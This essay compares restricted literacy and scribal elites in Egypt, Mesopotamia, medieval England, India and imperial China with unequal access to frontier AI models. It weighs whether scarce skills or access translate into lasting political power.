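# Could Unequal Access to Frontier AI Recreate the Power of Literate Elites?

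## Restricted literacy and the comparison with AI

In ancient Egypt a scribe was a man who held a post in the state administration because he could read and write. Brukner Havelková, Dulíková and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Egyptian scribes and specific skeletal occupational risk markers (Abusir, Old Kingdom)*, class as scribes officials whose work ranged from writing up documents to running a department. They compared the skeletons of 69 men from the third millennium BCE and found more arthritis in the scribes' jaws, necks and shoulders, probably from long hours of sitting cross-legged and handling rush pens. Scribes still had a better life than most. In the *Satire of the Trades*, in *The Literature of Ancient Egypt* (2003), a father named Dua-Khety takes his son up the Nile to a school for the children of magistrates. He tells the boy that he has seen men beaten and that writing "saves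 one from work".

A society has restricted literacy when it uses writing but only a small group can read and write. That group is a literate elite if it holds political, legal or religious authority partly because it can read. Most premodern states that used writing had some form of restricted literacy, but not all of them had a literate elite in this sense, or at least historians disagree about which ones did.

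A few companies now build AI systems that do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, and largely decide who else may use them. If scribes turned a scarce skill into authority, perhaps the people with the strongest AI could do the same. The argument depends on how scarce literacy was and whether that scarcity gave scribes their authority.

### How many Egyptians could read

The usual estimate is that 1 to 5 percent of ancient Egyptians were literate. Zinn (2013), in *Literacy, Pharaonic Egypt*, reports that range and a slow rise from about 1 percent in the third millennium BCE to 7 percent in the fourth century BCE. She also mentions figures as high as 15 percent for towns such as Lahun, where the state housed the staff of its pyramid complexes. Haring (2021), in *Marking and writing in an Egyptian workmen's community*, puts literacy at no more than 1 percent for the whole period before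 Greek rule, which conflicts with Zinn's 7 percent. Haring's figure is for full literacy, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not a factor of seven.

Nobody in ancient Egypt counted readers, so scholars have to estimate the literacy rate. They start from the elite, use the monuments and writers they can identify to estimate how many people were literate, and divide by an estimate of the total population. Both numbers are guesses. The line between a reader and a non-reader is also unclear. Zinn suggests that some tomb workers could perhaps read an inscription on a wall but not draw up a legal document. Other people knew hieroglyphs, the script of monuments, but not the handwritten script of everyday business, or the other way round. When the pharaoh Akhenaten sent men to hack the name of the god Amun out of monuments, some of them also destroyed the same signs in unrelated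 words, because they recognised a few signs but could not follow the sentence. Counting people like them as literate would raise the percentage, perhaps by a lot. Some village scribes may not have been fully literate either, though they were at the top of village society.

The village of Deir el-Medina, across the river from Thebes, was an exception. It housed the workmen who cut and decorated the royal tombs in the Valley of the Kings. Haring (2003), in *From Oral Practice to Written Record in Ramesside Deir El-Medina*, cites earlier studies that put literacy among the adult men on the tomb's staff in the twelfth century BCE at about 25 to 30 percent, or 40 percent excluding the fishermen, woodcutters and other support staff who lived elsewhere. Andrea McDowell (2005), in Scientific American's *Daily Life in Ancient Egypt*, thinks that in some periods most men in the village could read and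 write.

Their work explains a good deal of this. Towards the end of the fourteenth century BCE the royal tombs began to carry elaborate painted reliefs full of hieroglyphs, so the draughtsmen had to be able to read. The number of texts from the village climbs steeply afterwards. But stonecutters learned too, and their job was to hack a tunnel into a mountain. McDowell puts that down to ambition and to living among neighbours who could read. The men also had time. Near the end of a reign they might spend only one day in four at the tomb, and flakes of limestone gave them something to write on. Fathers and grandfathers did much of the advanced teaching. (Some of the contrast with the rest of Egypt may lie in what survived, since the village stood on dry ground and the damp of the floodplain destroyed most of what people wrote elsewhere. Both Haring and McDowell nevertheless take the difference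 in literacy to be real.)

The stonecutters learned the same difficult writing as other literate Egyptians, so its difficulty alone cannot have kept the rest from reading. Teachers, spare time and a reason to learn must also have mattered. Some of the boys who learned never rose above the rank of stonecutter, and as far as anyone can tell, they could read but had no authority over anyone.

### Monopolies of knowledge and hard scripts

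A monopoly of knowledge, as used here, is one group's control of a society's main means of recording and communicating. The phrase comes from the Canadian political economist Harold Innis, who made his name studying railways, fur, fish and timber and turned to the history of media late in life. *The Tyranny of Now* (Nicholas Carr, The New Atlantis, 2025) recounts that Innis's first big lecture on media, in 1947, baffled the Royal Society of Canada.

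Innis (1949), in *The Bias of Communication*, argues that a society relying on one medium tends to favour the kinds of knowledge and institutions that suit it, which benefits the group that controls the medium. Stone and clay, for example, last for centuries but are hard to move, while papyrus is easy to carry but decays. In his account of Egypt, the authority of kings first rested on stone and hieroglyphs, and papyrus then became a more efficient competitor to stone. Royal authority began to decline after about 2540 BCE, while priests gained power and a profession of scribes developed. Much later the priests, protected by their difficult script, resisted Akhenaten's attempt to introduce a new imperial religion. The way out of this control came from the edges of the old empires, where Semitic-speaking traders needed a simpler script and reduced writing to twenty-two consonants.

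Innis thought that the monopolies that made priests strong also made their societies weak, but people who borrow the phrase often leave out the second part. He wrote that these monopolies "checked the growth of political organization", and he blamed the one in Egypt for the end of the Egyptian empire. His evidence for this very large claim is mostly that politics changed after a medium changed. That order of events cannot show which change caused the other, or whether something else caused both.

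Innis may not have meant his claim about monopolies of knowledge as a law. Comor (2017), in *Ubiquitous Media and Monopolies of Knowledge*, argues that Innis was describing tendencies, so a widespread medium makes such a monopoly possible but does not guarantee one. Comor also shows that Innis used the term very broadly, applying it to the price system and to school textbooks, where the "monopoly" is a habit of thought that the powerful and their critics can share. Under that definition nearly everything qualifies, and the comparison with AI would hold whatever the facts were. The narrower definition, control by an identifiable group, can at least be checked by looking for the group.

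The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt emphasised the script more. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), which Goody reprinted in *Literacy in Traditional Societies* (1968), they suggested calling civilisations such as Sumer, Egypt and China "oligoliterate", from the Greek for "few", because only a small proportion of their people could use writing.

Goody and Watt argue that scripts whose signs stand mainly for words restricted literacy because learners had to master so many signs. Simplified Assyrian cuneiform required at least six hundred, and Egyptian hieroglyphs about as many. Chinese required some three thousand for reasonable literacy, and full proficiency took about twenty years. Only people with long professional training could learn such scripts. Goody and Watt observe that in Egypt, Mesopotamia and China these people formed and maintained a governing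 bureaucracy of religious, administrative and commercial experts. The experts had a reason to preserve the gap between themselves and everyone else, and Sumerian and Akkadian scribes treated writing as a "secret treasure". Because the experts' position depended on the existing order, they also tended to resist changes to it.

The six hundred signs are a natural barrier, meaning one that comes from cost or difficulty. An imposed barrier is one that somebody with authority creates, such as a ban, a licence or an approved list. The scribes' secrecy is closer to an imposed barrier, at least where they had the authority to enforce it. Goody and Watt think that the natural barrier gave rise to the elite, though they allow that other features of these societies may explain why the scripts stayed hard. Their own essay also includes a case that is difficult for this thesis to explain. Hebrew speakers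 adopted a script of twenty-two letters, but about six centuries passed before their religious texts became open to anyone who chose to study them. Other scholars have raised stronger objections. Baines (1983), in *Literacy and ancient Egyptian society*, doubts that writing was an overriding factor in Egypt's stability.

### What the scarce thing is in the case of AI

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which a developer adjusts by training the model on text and other data until it gives useful answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not the public can use it or has heard of it.

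Developers of frontier models often keep the parameters on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Customers send requests and get answers back, and the developer can set the price, refuse certain requests or close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. The largest open-weight models still need expensive computers, so cost limits who can run them even though the developer no longer controls access.

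Once a model works, the developer's staff can use it before its release to write software, do research or plan the company's next move, while everyone else still has only its predecessor. The company may later release it to the public, offer it only to chosen customers, or never release it. Developers already sort people, from laboratory staff to free users, into access tiers, whose members get the same models on the same terms.

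The parallel with literacy is loose, because a company can take its model away from a customer in an afternoon, while nobody could take reading away from a stonecutter who had learned it. The customer is perhaps more like a scribe's client than a scribe. Zinn notes that contracts in Greco-Roman Egypt routinely recorded that one party was illiterate and that a professional scribe or a trusted person had written or checked the agreement for him. The illiterate party could use writing without having the skill himself, but he had to trust whoever wrote or checked the document.

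### Three questions that the comparison merges

The argument that a few people will have the best AI, and will therefore rule as the scribes did, contains three claims: access is unequal, unequal access gives political power, and that power lasts. Each claim can be true even if the next is false, but evidence for one is often offered as if it proved all three.

Whether access is unequal depends on what one measures, as the trouble over Egyptian literacy percentages shows. Besides counting the people who have the skill, one needs to know how much others can do without it, by hiring a scribe or using a slightly weaker model. For AI, the useful measure is the access gap, which is the difference in usable capability between two groups. This gap can come from the quality of their models, how much they can use them, or how well they know how to use them. It would be evidence of serious inequality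 if one group regularly used its models to do valuable things that outsiders could not do at any price they could afford. If outsiders can soon do the same things with a public or open-weight model, that is evidence against serious inequality, even if access to the newest model is still restricted.

Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people, such as setting laws or taxes or judging disputes, or to stop others from making them. According to Baines, the few Egyptians who could read were all officials of the state. If that is right, the Egyptian record makes it hard to tell whether they had authority because they could read or learned to read because their families already had authority. Dua-Khety's son, for example, was going to school with the children of magistrates. Cases in which literacy and rank did not go together are better evidence. Literate people of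 low birth who rose to office through their skill would suggest that literacy gave people power, as would a ruler with soldiers and land who had to give way because only his clerks could read the records. Literate stonecutters with no authority count against that idea, and so would illiterate kings who dismissed their scribes at will. Similarly, a company's wealth or the excellence of its AI model is not yet evidence of political power. It would be evidence if the company, or a government office with privileged access, prevailed over courts, legislatures or rival officials by using a capability they lacked. If the company with the best model still does what the regulator tells it to, that is evidence against its having such power.

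How long the power lasts needs separate evidence. Hieroglyphic writing stayed much the same for three thousand years, but in Innis's history, power moved from kings to priests within that time. The barrier outlived particular groups that had profited from it. A group that kept its offices for generations while its skill stayed scarce would support the claim that the power lasts. A group that used its head start to acquire something else, such as land or the right to appoint judges, and stayed in place after everyone could read would support it more weakly, because scarcity would explain how the group rose but not why it remained. Authority that declines with diffusion, the spread of a technology or skill from its first holders to the rest of society, would count against the claim. The timescale is much shorter with AI. A six-month lead would have meant nothing to a scribe, whose training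 took years. For a company or government with a frontier model, the question is whether six months is long enough to do something that others cannot later undo.

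## How control of writing became political power

People who could read and write could gain authority in four main ways. They could keep a government's records, supply the documents that courts accepted as proof, say what a sacred text required, or pass an examination that led to office. One person might do several of these, as medieval bishops often did. The four ways worked differently, and the evidence that literacy itself gave people authority is much stronger for some than for others.

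### Administration

A ruler who wants to tax farmers needs to know how much they grow. As the political scientist David Stasavage explains in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), a ruler who asks for too little loses revenue, and one who asks for too much risks a revolt or driving farmers off the land. But only the villagers know the size of the harvest. According to Stasavage, rulers could get this information by governing jointly with a council, whose members expected a say in return, or by sending their own officials to measure the fields. Officials spread over a large territory have to store and send many figures, and writing made that much easier.

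In Mesopotamia, accounting came before writing. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) describes how administrators first used clay tokens to stand for quantities of goods. Later they sealed the tokens inside clay balls, sometimes also pressing them into the outside. They then replaced the balls with flat tablets that had marks for the number and a sign for the commodity. Around 3300 BCE, scribes at Uruk, by far the largest city in the region, developed what Benati and colleagues call true writing. Their tablets could list people as well as goods and record several transactions in one document. An official who had not been present could now check who had delivered grain and who still owed it. Nearly all of the 3,000 to 5,000 earliest texts from Uruk are administrative.

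An Egyptian letter from about the tenth or eleventh century BCE, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Scribal Education*, suggests what such documents meant to a farmer. Shed-su-khonsu, a temple official and scribe, had told a young Kushite that he could no longer plough a field, but changed his mind after his wife objected. He wrote to tell the young man to go on ploughing and to keep the letter as his authorisation. If anyone argued, the young man should take it to a man with the title "Scribe of the Reckoning". His claim to the field now depended on a letter and on a scribe who would read it. But Shed-su-khonsu already controlled the field before he wrote the letter, and he used it only to tell other people what he had decided.

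It is harder to establish whether writing made whole governments stronger. Benati and colleagues collected data on 32 Mesopotamian and Iranian polities at fifty-year intervals between 3450 and 2900 BCE. Those that adopted writing had more and larger government buildings. They also had more images of officials at work and of a "priest-king", which the researchers treat as signs of a layered bureaucracy. Writing made no difference to fortifications or metal weapons. These findings seem to be good evidence that scribes helped rulers administer their states, but not that they helped with conquest.

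Most of the effect disappears, however, once the analysis accounts for whether a religious elite governed the place. Writing spread to cities that temples ran but not to places where leading families ruled through their kin, and neither a city's size nor its distance from Uruk explains the pattern. Benati and colleagues suggest that temples adopted writing because they organised large numbers of unrelated people and needed formal ways to hold them to their obligations, and that writing then made the temples more capable. That may be right, but temples that were already powerful might have put up large buildings without writing, and the data are consistent with that too.

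Other work also suggests that taxation came before writing. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, mapped 868 cultures onto a tree of the world's languages to estimate which institutions came first. They found that writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes, though they warn that their model's assumptions limit any causal conclusion. Stasavage reports that 49 percent of societies living mainly on cereals used writing or something like it, against 13 percent of those living mainly on tubers. Officials can store and count grain because it keeps, while most tubers have to be eaten soon after the harvest. Some large states had no writing. The Inka ran theirs with knotted strings called khipu, which were so complicated that only an administrative elite could use them.

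Even if writing did not create the first rulers, it may have changed how much they had to concede to everyone else. Stasavage found that councils were equally common in societies with and without writing, although he had expected fewer in those with it. In societies without writing, however, councils were more common where crop yields varied a lot from place to place, which is where a ruler would most need local knowledge. He found no such association in societies with writing. Stasavage interprets this to mean that written records removed the people's advantage in information. The evidence is rather indirect, and it is especially weak for Sumer, because most of the societies in his sample date from between 1800 and 1950.

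The records also made rulers depend on the people who kept them. Goody and Watt write that Mesopotamian kings were illiterate, and that Ashurbanipal, in the seventh century BCE, boasted of being the first to master the "clerkly skill". Shulgi of Ur had made a similar boast some fourteen centuries earlier, but the boast would have been pointless if most kings could read. A king who cannot read a tablet has to trust the man who reads it to him, and that man can hide a debt or lose a complaint. Egyptian school texts promised scribes greater power. Zinn quotes the *Instruction of Ani*, which says "One will do all you say if you are versed in writings". But scribes wrote these texts to promote their profession to boys training for it, so the texts are weak evidence of the power scribes actually had. In Mesopotamia the palace employed the scribes and probably paid for their schooling. They had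 many chances to cheat the king, but this did not give them the power to overrule him.

### Law

In eleventh-century England, people who needed to know who owned a piece of land usually asked the oldest men in the district. The historian Michael Clanchy has traced how documents replaced them. A donor might hand over a knife, a horn or a cup so that everyone would remember the gift. *Tenacious Letters* (1980) describes the broken knife with which Stephen de Bulmer gave away a chapel in the mid-twelfth century. Durham cathedral kept the knife, with a scrap of parchment attached to the handle. The parchment records the details of the gift, but it is smaller than the knife and was made with little care. Even the clergy could be scornful of documents. In a dispute at Canterbury in 1102, one side dismissed the pope's letters as "sheepskins blackened with ink".

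The Norman Conquest of 1066 gave the new landlords a reason to want better evidence than memory. *The Norman Conquest and Anglo-Saxon literacy* (Clanchy, 2008) points out that witnesses still testified in English, and the conquerors had no good way to judge their reliability. Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record* (2013) calls record-making "initially a product of distrust rather than social progress". Royal officials made surveys and sent out writs, so churchmen and eventually laymen began to keep their own records. About 2,000 charters and writs survive from the whole Anglo-Saxon period, compared with tens of thousands from the thirteenth century. Clanchy estimates that scribes may have written eight million charters in that century for smallholders and serfs alone.

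The courts raised the value of these documents by demanding them. From the thirteenth century, a plaintiff who wanted a common-law court to uphold an agreement had to produce written evidence. Edward I (reigned 1272–1307) tried to apply the same standard to the great landowners. In the *quo warranto* ("by what warrant") cases, his attorneys argued that only a specific statement in a charter could justify a privilege. But many families had acquired their privileges before anyone thought a charter necessary. The Earl Warenne is supposed to have shown the judges a rusty sword from the time of the Conquest and told them it was his warrant.

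Applied strictly, the rule would have stripped nearly all the magnates of their rights, but the government suspended the cases in the 1290s and accepted possession "from time out of mind" as a good claim. The magnates were too powerful for the king's lawyers to dispossess them over missing documents. Clanchy thinks the lawyers still established the principle for the future. If he is right, written proof came to govern property in general, but only after the magnates, who had the most to lose, had won an exemption for their long-held rights.

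Monasteries were in a better position than most landowners. Their members could read the Latin of the charters, and they kept archives in or beside their churches, among the relics. They could also forge evidence they lacked. The abbot of Chertsey used a forged charter against Edward's attorneys and won. According to Clanchy, monks often forged title deeds to property they already owned, and they may have seen this as updating an old gift, because the donor's wishes were clear to them and the courts now wanted those wishes in writing. Abbeys could manufacture proof in a way that an illiterate knight could not, which is probably the clearest case in English law of literacy itself determining who kept what.

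The advantage spread beyond the clergy. Clanchy's main argument is that lay literacy grew out of bureaucracy, because the demands of the Exchequer (the royal finance office) and the courts forced knights and townsmen to keep records too. Only the king is known to have had a seal for authenticating documents in the 1050s, but by Edward I's reign a statute required even serfs to own one. Most serfs still could not read, but they transferred land to each other using charters that others wrote for them.

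English criminal law rewarded reading more directly. From about 1164, a clergyman accused of a serious crime in a royal court could claim "benefit of clergy" and have a church court try him instead. Royal courts punished felony by hanging, which church courts almost never imposed. *Have Mercy upon Me O Lord* (Skousen, 2013) describes a priest in 1327 who convinced the court with his ordination papers and remarked that a layman would now be hanged. Some defendants had no papers, and clerical dress and a shaven crown were easy to fake, so many courts added a reading test (*Escape the Noose*, a 2010 podcast from the Colonial Williamsburg museum). The usual passage was the opening of Psalm 51, "Have mercy upon me, O God", known as the neck verse.

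The test made sense when hardly anyone except the clergy could read. As laymen learned, they claimed the privilege too, and some who could not read learned the verse by heart. Parliament responded in 1489 by allowing men who could read but were not in holy orders to claim it only once, and a court officer branded each claimant's thumb to prevent a second attempt. Under Edward VI, peers escaped punishment for most first offences even if they were illiterate, according to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Benefit of Clergy* (1907). An act of 1576 ended the church's part in the procedure. The playwright Ben Jonson, a layman, killed an actor in a duel in 1598 and saved his life by reading aloud. By Skousen's account, at the practice's seventeenth-century height defendants tried to claim clergy in 47 percent of felony cases.

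England dropped the reading test for benefit of clergy in about 1706, and Virginia did so in 1732. By then judges were using the plea to spare first offenders, and a reading test was an odd way to choose them. Congress abolished the privilege in the American federal courts in 1790, and Parliament abolished it in England in 1827. For more than four centuries, reading could save a man from execution, but it gave him no authority over anyone. The privilege came from the church's separate jurisdiction, and courts used reading as a convenient way to check who fell under it.

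### Sacred texts

In medieval western Europe the Bible, the liturgy and church law were in Latin. By about 800 most people could no longer follow Latin, even where their own speech descended from it, and in 813 a church council at Tours told bishops to preach in the language of their listeners. The texts stayed in Latin, so a farmer who wanted to know whether he could marry his cousin or eat meat on a Friday had to ask a priest. After 1215 the church required every adult to confess to a priest at least once a year. A priest could refuse absolution, and a bishop could excommunicate, which cut a person off from the sacraments and, in principle, from the company of other Christians. The clergy could therefore enforce their reading of the texts with penalties that believers feared.

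In 1076 Pope Gregory VII excommunicated King Henry IV of Germany and released his subjects from their oaths of loyalty. Gregory justified this with the Gospel of Matthew, in which Christ gives Peter the power to bind and loose on earth and in heaven, and pointed out that Christ had made no exception for kings. Some German princes who already wanted to be rid of Henry threatened to replace him unless he obtained absolution. In January 1077 Henry went to the castle of Canossa in northern Italy and did penance in the snow until Gregory absolved him.

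But Henry also had educated clergy, who answered Gregory with verses of their own. When the pope excommunicated him a second time in 1080, Henry backed a rival pope. Four years later he took Rome, and Gregory died in exile. A warlord could not have made Gregory's claim, because he had no standing to say what scripture demanded of a king. But the claim worked in 1077, when armed men found it useful, and failed in 1084, when Henry's army was stronger. The clergy's ordinary income also depended partly on rulers. In 779 Charlemagne ordered his subjects to pay a tithe to the church, though Stasavage notes that he had little success raising taxes for himself.

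Not every priest could read well either. In 1222 the dean of Salisbury examined the clergy around Sonning in Berkshire. He asked one of them which word governed *Te* ("thee") at the start of the central prayer of the Mass. The man, who had been saying Mass already, guessed *Pater*, because the Father governs everything. His authority over his parishioners came from ordination and seems to have had little to do with his Latin.

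The Brahmins, the priestly class in Hindu society, controlled the Veda, a large body of sacred hymns and ritual texts, with hardly any use of writing. They passed it on by word of mouth. Students memorised it word by word and then in interlocking patterns of repetition, which made mistakes easy to hear. Brahmin legal treatises allowed men of the three upper classes to study the Veda but allowed only Brahmins to teach it. They excluded Shudras, the class assigned to service. The treatise ascribed to Gautama prescribes pouring molten tin or lac into the ears of a Shudra who deliberately listens to a recitation. The Brahmins who composed these rules were describing how they thought society should work, and it is doubtful how often anyone enforced this one. A passage in the *Mahabharata*, the Sanskrit epic, condemns people to hell for writing down the Veda.

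Indians had used writing for centuries by the time of that passage, so the Brahmins could have written the Veda down much earlier. They had religious reasons to pass it on orally, and a written copy would also have let people study without a teacher. Kings, who in theory came from a different class, needed Brahmins for their rituals and often for advice. In both India and Europe, the clergy's position seems to have depended on deciding who could teach and interpret the text. Scarce literacy helped them do that where the text was in a book, but the Brahmins did not depend on it because they taught the Veda orally.

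### Examinations

Imperial China made knowledge of difficult texts a formal qualification for government. The examinations began around 600 CE and became a major source of officials under the Song dynasty (960–1279). Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, from 1368, a candidate started with a series of local tests. If he passed, he became a licentiate, which exempted him from labour service and protected him from a magistrate's beatings but did not normally bring a post. Every three years licentiates could sit the provincial examination, writing for days in individual cells, and only a few in a hundred passed. Those who did could take the metropolitan examination in the capital and then the palace examination, which ranked the successful candidates.

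Those at the top of the list joined the central government. Many others became county magistrates, who each collected taxes and judged lawsuits for perhaps a couple of hundred thousand people. About 50,000 men passed the highest exam in the five and a half centuries of the Ming and Qing, or roughly a hundred a year.

The core of the syllabus was the Four Books and the Five Classics, Confucian texts that run to more than 400,000 characters by the usual count. A boy might start memorising them at six or seven and finish in his teens. He then had to learn to write about them in a rigid form, the "eight-legged essay", and to follow an approved commentary. Many shopkeepers could read well enough to keep accounts, but they had no more chance of office than people who could not read at all. From the early eleventh century, clerks covered the candidates' names and recopied their papers so that examiners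 could not identify them by name or handwriting.

Other uses of writing helped the system grow. Richardson (2023), in *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, mentions that the script was standardised in the third century BCE, which allowed officials to communicate across large areas. Stasavage adds that people who could not understand each other's dialects could read the same characters. In later work with Cheng and Wang, which Benati and colleagues summarise, he argues that Tang and Song rulers used woodblock printing to recruit from a larger pool of talent. In this case, printing spread the texts and also strengthened the bureaucracy that examined people on them.

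This route provides the best evidence of the four that learning could lead to power, because some of the successful candidates came from families that had none. In *The Ladder of Success in Imperial China* (1962), the historian Ping-ti Ho traced the ancestors of about 12,000 men who had passed the highest examination under the Ming and Qing. About 30 percent had no degree-holder among their fathers, grandfathers or great-grandfathers. Later historians objected that Ho had left out uncles, in-laws and richer branches of the same lineage, who often paid for a promising boy's education. So the share of real outsiders was probably lower, perhaps much lower. But even a family with land and connections had to produce someone who could pass, and many failed for generations.

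The emperor decided what examination candidates had to know. In 1394 the founder of the Ming dynasty had scholars cut 85 passages from the *Mencius*, one of the Four Books, largely because they justified resistance to bad rulers or put the people above the throne. He also barred examiners from using those passages. He had already suspended the examinations for about a decade because he thought they produced men with no practical ability. A candidate who mastered the canon could end up governing a county, but he had no say in what it contained, and the court could abolish the examinations, as it did in 1905.

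### What kept literacy scarce

All four routes were valuable only while few people could take them. Goody and Watt mainly emphasize a natural barrier, the number of signs people had to learn. Alphabets were much easier, and Plato's *Laws* allowed three years for learning to read and write. But cuneiform complicates this explanation. Goody and Watt acknowledge that under Hammurabi, in the eighteenth century BCE, reading and writing Akkadian was no longer confined to a small group. Benati and colleagues likewise report that merchants took up writing after about 2000 BCE and that private archives multiplied. The full script was as hard as before, but merchants had a use for writing and could write a business letter with far fewer signs than a scholar needed.

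The cost of materials also mattered, though perhaps less than one might expect. Papyrus was expensive, so Egyptian pupils practised on flakes of limestone, which were free near the edge of the desert. Poorer people sometimes wrote legal documents on them too. The price of papyrus limited how much people wrote, and probably how many books they owned, but it need not have stopped anyone from learning to write.

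Training was a greater obstacle, since a family had to do without a son's labour for years. In most periods only the sons of the Egyptian elite received a scribal education, according to *Scribal Education*. The exception was the Middle Kingdom, from about 1980 to 1630 BCE, when the state ran short of scribes, so more places opened and boys from outside the elite could rise. The script had not become easier, which suggests that somebody had been keeping the number of scribes down, or at least had seen no reason to raise it.

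Some barriers are therefore hard to classify, because the skill is naturally difficult but an institution imposes the need for it. Latin was hard for an English ploughman to learn, just as six hundred signs were for an Egyptian one, but he needed it only because the church kept its texts in Latin. Similarly, a Chinese shopkeeper who could already read had to memorise the classics only because the court examined people on them. An institution that wants to remain exclusive can keep many people out this way without formally barring them.

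Authorities banned texts outright when difficulty no longer kept people from reading them. In the 1380s and 1390s, followers of the Oxford theologian John Wyclif translated the whole Bible into English. Wyclif had attacked the clergy's wealth and some central doctrines, and the church regarded his followers, the Lollards, as heretics. Thomas Arundel, the archbishop of Canterbury, drew up rules at a council in Oxford in 1407 and issued them in 1409. They forbade anyone to translate any text of scripture into English on his own authority, or to read, in public or in private, any such translation made in Wyclif's time or since until the local bishop or a provincial council had approved it. Offenders faced excommunication and punishment as supporters of heresy. Other articles required preachers to have a licence and the heads of Oxford colleges to inquire every month into their members' opinions.

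Arundel's stated reason was that translation is dangerous because meaning is hard to preserve between languages, and that even St Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin, admitted to mistakes. His rules as a whole leave little doubt that he also worried about who would interpret the Bible. Learning to read English remained legal. Arundel imposed an approval system for one book, and historians disagree about whether he meant it to work as a ban. No bishop is known to have approved a complete English Bible under it, though Arundel did approve a devotional life of Christ that Nicholas Love had adapted from Latin for lay readers. Still, about 250 manuscripts of the Wycliffite translation survive, more than of any other work in Middle English, and some belonged to respectable owners. The rules were most dangerous to people already suspected of heresy, because an English Bible could be used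 as evidence against them.

Laws in the American South prohibited teaching enslaved people to write. South Carolina passed the first in 1740, the year after a slave rebellion on the Stono River. It set a fine of a hundred pounds for teaching a slave to write or employing one as a scribe, on the ground that this might cause "great inconveniences". A slave who could write could forge the pass he needed to travel. The law did not mention reading, which still seemed useful for religious instruction.

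Most of the laws against reading came about ninety years later. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, published an *Appeal* that urged slaves to resist, and copies soon reached southern ports. That December, Georgia banned teaching any Black person, slave or free, to read or write. The preamble to North Carolina's 1830 act said that teaching slaves to read and write "has a tendency to excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and to produce rebellion. A white person who taught a slave, or gave him a book or pamphlet, faced a fine of one hundred to two hundred dollars or imprisonment. For the same offense, a free Black person faced a fine, imprisonment or twenty to thirty-nine lashes. A slave who taught another slave faced thirty-nine lashes. The act allowed slaves to be taught arithmetic, presumably because owners wanted slaves who could count.

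Virginia restricted schools for Black people in April 1831. That August, Nat Turner, a preacher who could read, led a rebellion there that killed about 55 white people. Alabama passed a ban in 1832, and South Carolina extended its existing ban to cover reading in 1834. Several slave states, including Maryland, never passed such a law. But when Frederick Douglass was a boy in Baltimore, his master's wife began teaching him to read, and his master stopped her, saying that learning would make him unfit to be a slave. Douglass taught himself with the help of white boys in the street, and in 1836 he wrote passes for himself and several friends who were planning to escape. Most estimates of the share of enslaved people who could read by 1860 are between 5 and 10 percent.

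Legislators had to impose this barrier because little of the natural one remained. The alphabet was easy to learn, print was cheap, and most white southerners could read. Slaveholders held power through law and violence rather than through literacy. Even an illiterate white man could ride with the slave patrol and demand to see a pass he could not read. Slaveholders banned reading because they thought it threatened them.

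## Why many literate groups served rulers instead of ruling

Some emperors were in much the same position as a slave patroller who could not read the passes he checked. Justin I, a peasant's son who had risen through the army, ruled the eastern Roman Empire from 518 to 527. The historian Procopius writes in the *Secret History* (Standard Ebooks edition) that Justin used his military power to seize the throne and could neither read nor write. Emperors signed their edicts by hand, so Justin's clerks carved a four-letter Latin word into a block of wood and guided his pen along the letters.

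Procopius adds that Proclus, the official who assisted Justin, "managed everything to suit himself", but Procopius is an unreliable source on this. Fordham University's introduction to the book calls it "a massive attack" on the character of Justinian, Justin's nephew and heir, so Procopius had a reason to make Justin look foolish. Even if Proclus had that much control, Justin kept the throne until he died and left it to his chosen successor.

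The Mughal emperor Akbar, who ruled much of India from 1556 to 1605, probably could not read either, though some historians doubt this. He had books read aloud to him and owned a library of about 24,000 volumes. The leading Muslim scholars at his court could read the texts of religious law themselves, but Akbar commanded the army. In 1579 he got them to sign a declaration that he could choose between their interpretations wherever they disagreed. Some signed unwillingly, and he soon sent two of the most senior ones away to Mecca.

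### Officials who depended on the ruler

Most scribes had much less influence than Proclus. In Egypt they were state officials who generally kept working when the state changed hands. Udjahorresnet commanded ships for the last two pharaohs before Persia conquered Egypt in 525 BCE. According to the inscription on his statue, he then became chief physician to the conqueror, Cambyses, and composed the king's royal titles in Egyptian. A later Persian king, Darius, sent him to restore the institution at Sais where scribes copied and studied texts. He says he staffed it with the sons of well-born men. The Persians needed people like him, but he had no say in whether they ruled Egypt.

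The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1968 in English), argues that being indispensable does not by itself give a group power. If it did, slaves would have held power wherever the economy ran on slave labour. Weber thought a trained body of officials will work for anyone who gains control of it, so an occupying army only has to replace the people at the top. Bismarck spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him. When he resigned, he was surprised that they carried on as if nothing much had happened.

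Weber also thought officials could be powerful. He described a ruler facing trained officials as a "dilettante" facing experts, and said officials increase their advantage by keeping secrets. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but by Weber's account his officials ignored them. They had political power, since they blocked a reform the king wanted. Literacy cannot explain that power, because Frederick read and wrote constantly. His officials knew the administration better than he did, and noble landowners who profited from serfdom also opposed the reform.

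### Whether writing has effects of its own

Goody and Watt discussed difficult scripts and closed professions, but they also thought that writing changed how people reason. They gave the alphabet a large part in the intellectual and political changes of ancient Greece. *Literacy* (Turin and Hanks, 2021) reports that scholars in this tradition held that written records let people separate history from myth, and that literacy expanded a society's capacity for abstract thought. If that were right, a literate elite might owe its position to thinking better than everyone else, whatever offices its members held.

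In his 1983 article, Baines argues that writing cannot explain why radical change failed in Egypt and succeeded in Greece. Egyptians had writing from about 3000 BCE and made it part of their pictorial display, but they did not produce continuous texts until about 2600. Literary works followed in the Middle Kingdom, and some further kinds of text in the New Kingdom. The system lasted into late Roman times, alongside Greek. Baines concludes that people realised the potential of writing in stages, over millennia, and that writing may have had something to do with stability and change in Egypt but was not an overriding factor.

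The dates seem to support him. Egypt was a single kingdom by about 3000 BCE, so kings had ruled it for centuries before anyone could write a long order for them. Short labels and lists may still have helped them collect taxes.

It is also unclear how distinct a group Egyptian scribes were. *An archaeological discussion of writing practice*, a thesis on Egyptian writing equipment, catalogues pens and palettes from documented excavations and compares them with finds from Balat, a site in the western desert. The evidence for writing at Balat was more diffuse, and the thesis suggests that Egyptologists have relied too much on pens and palettes in treating scribes as a separate class. Evidence from one site is not conclusive, but if scribes did not form a distinct group, they would have found it hard to act together.

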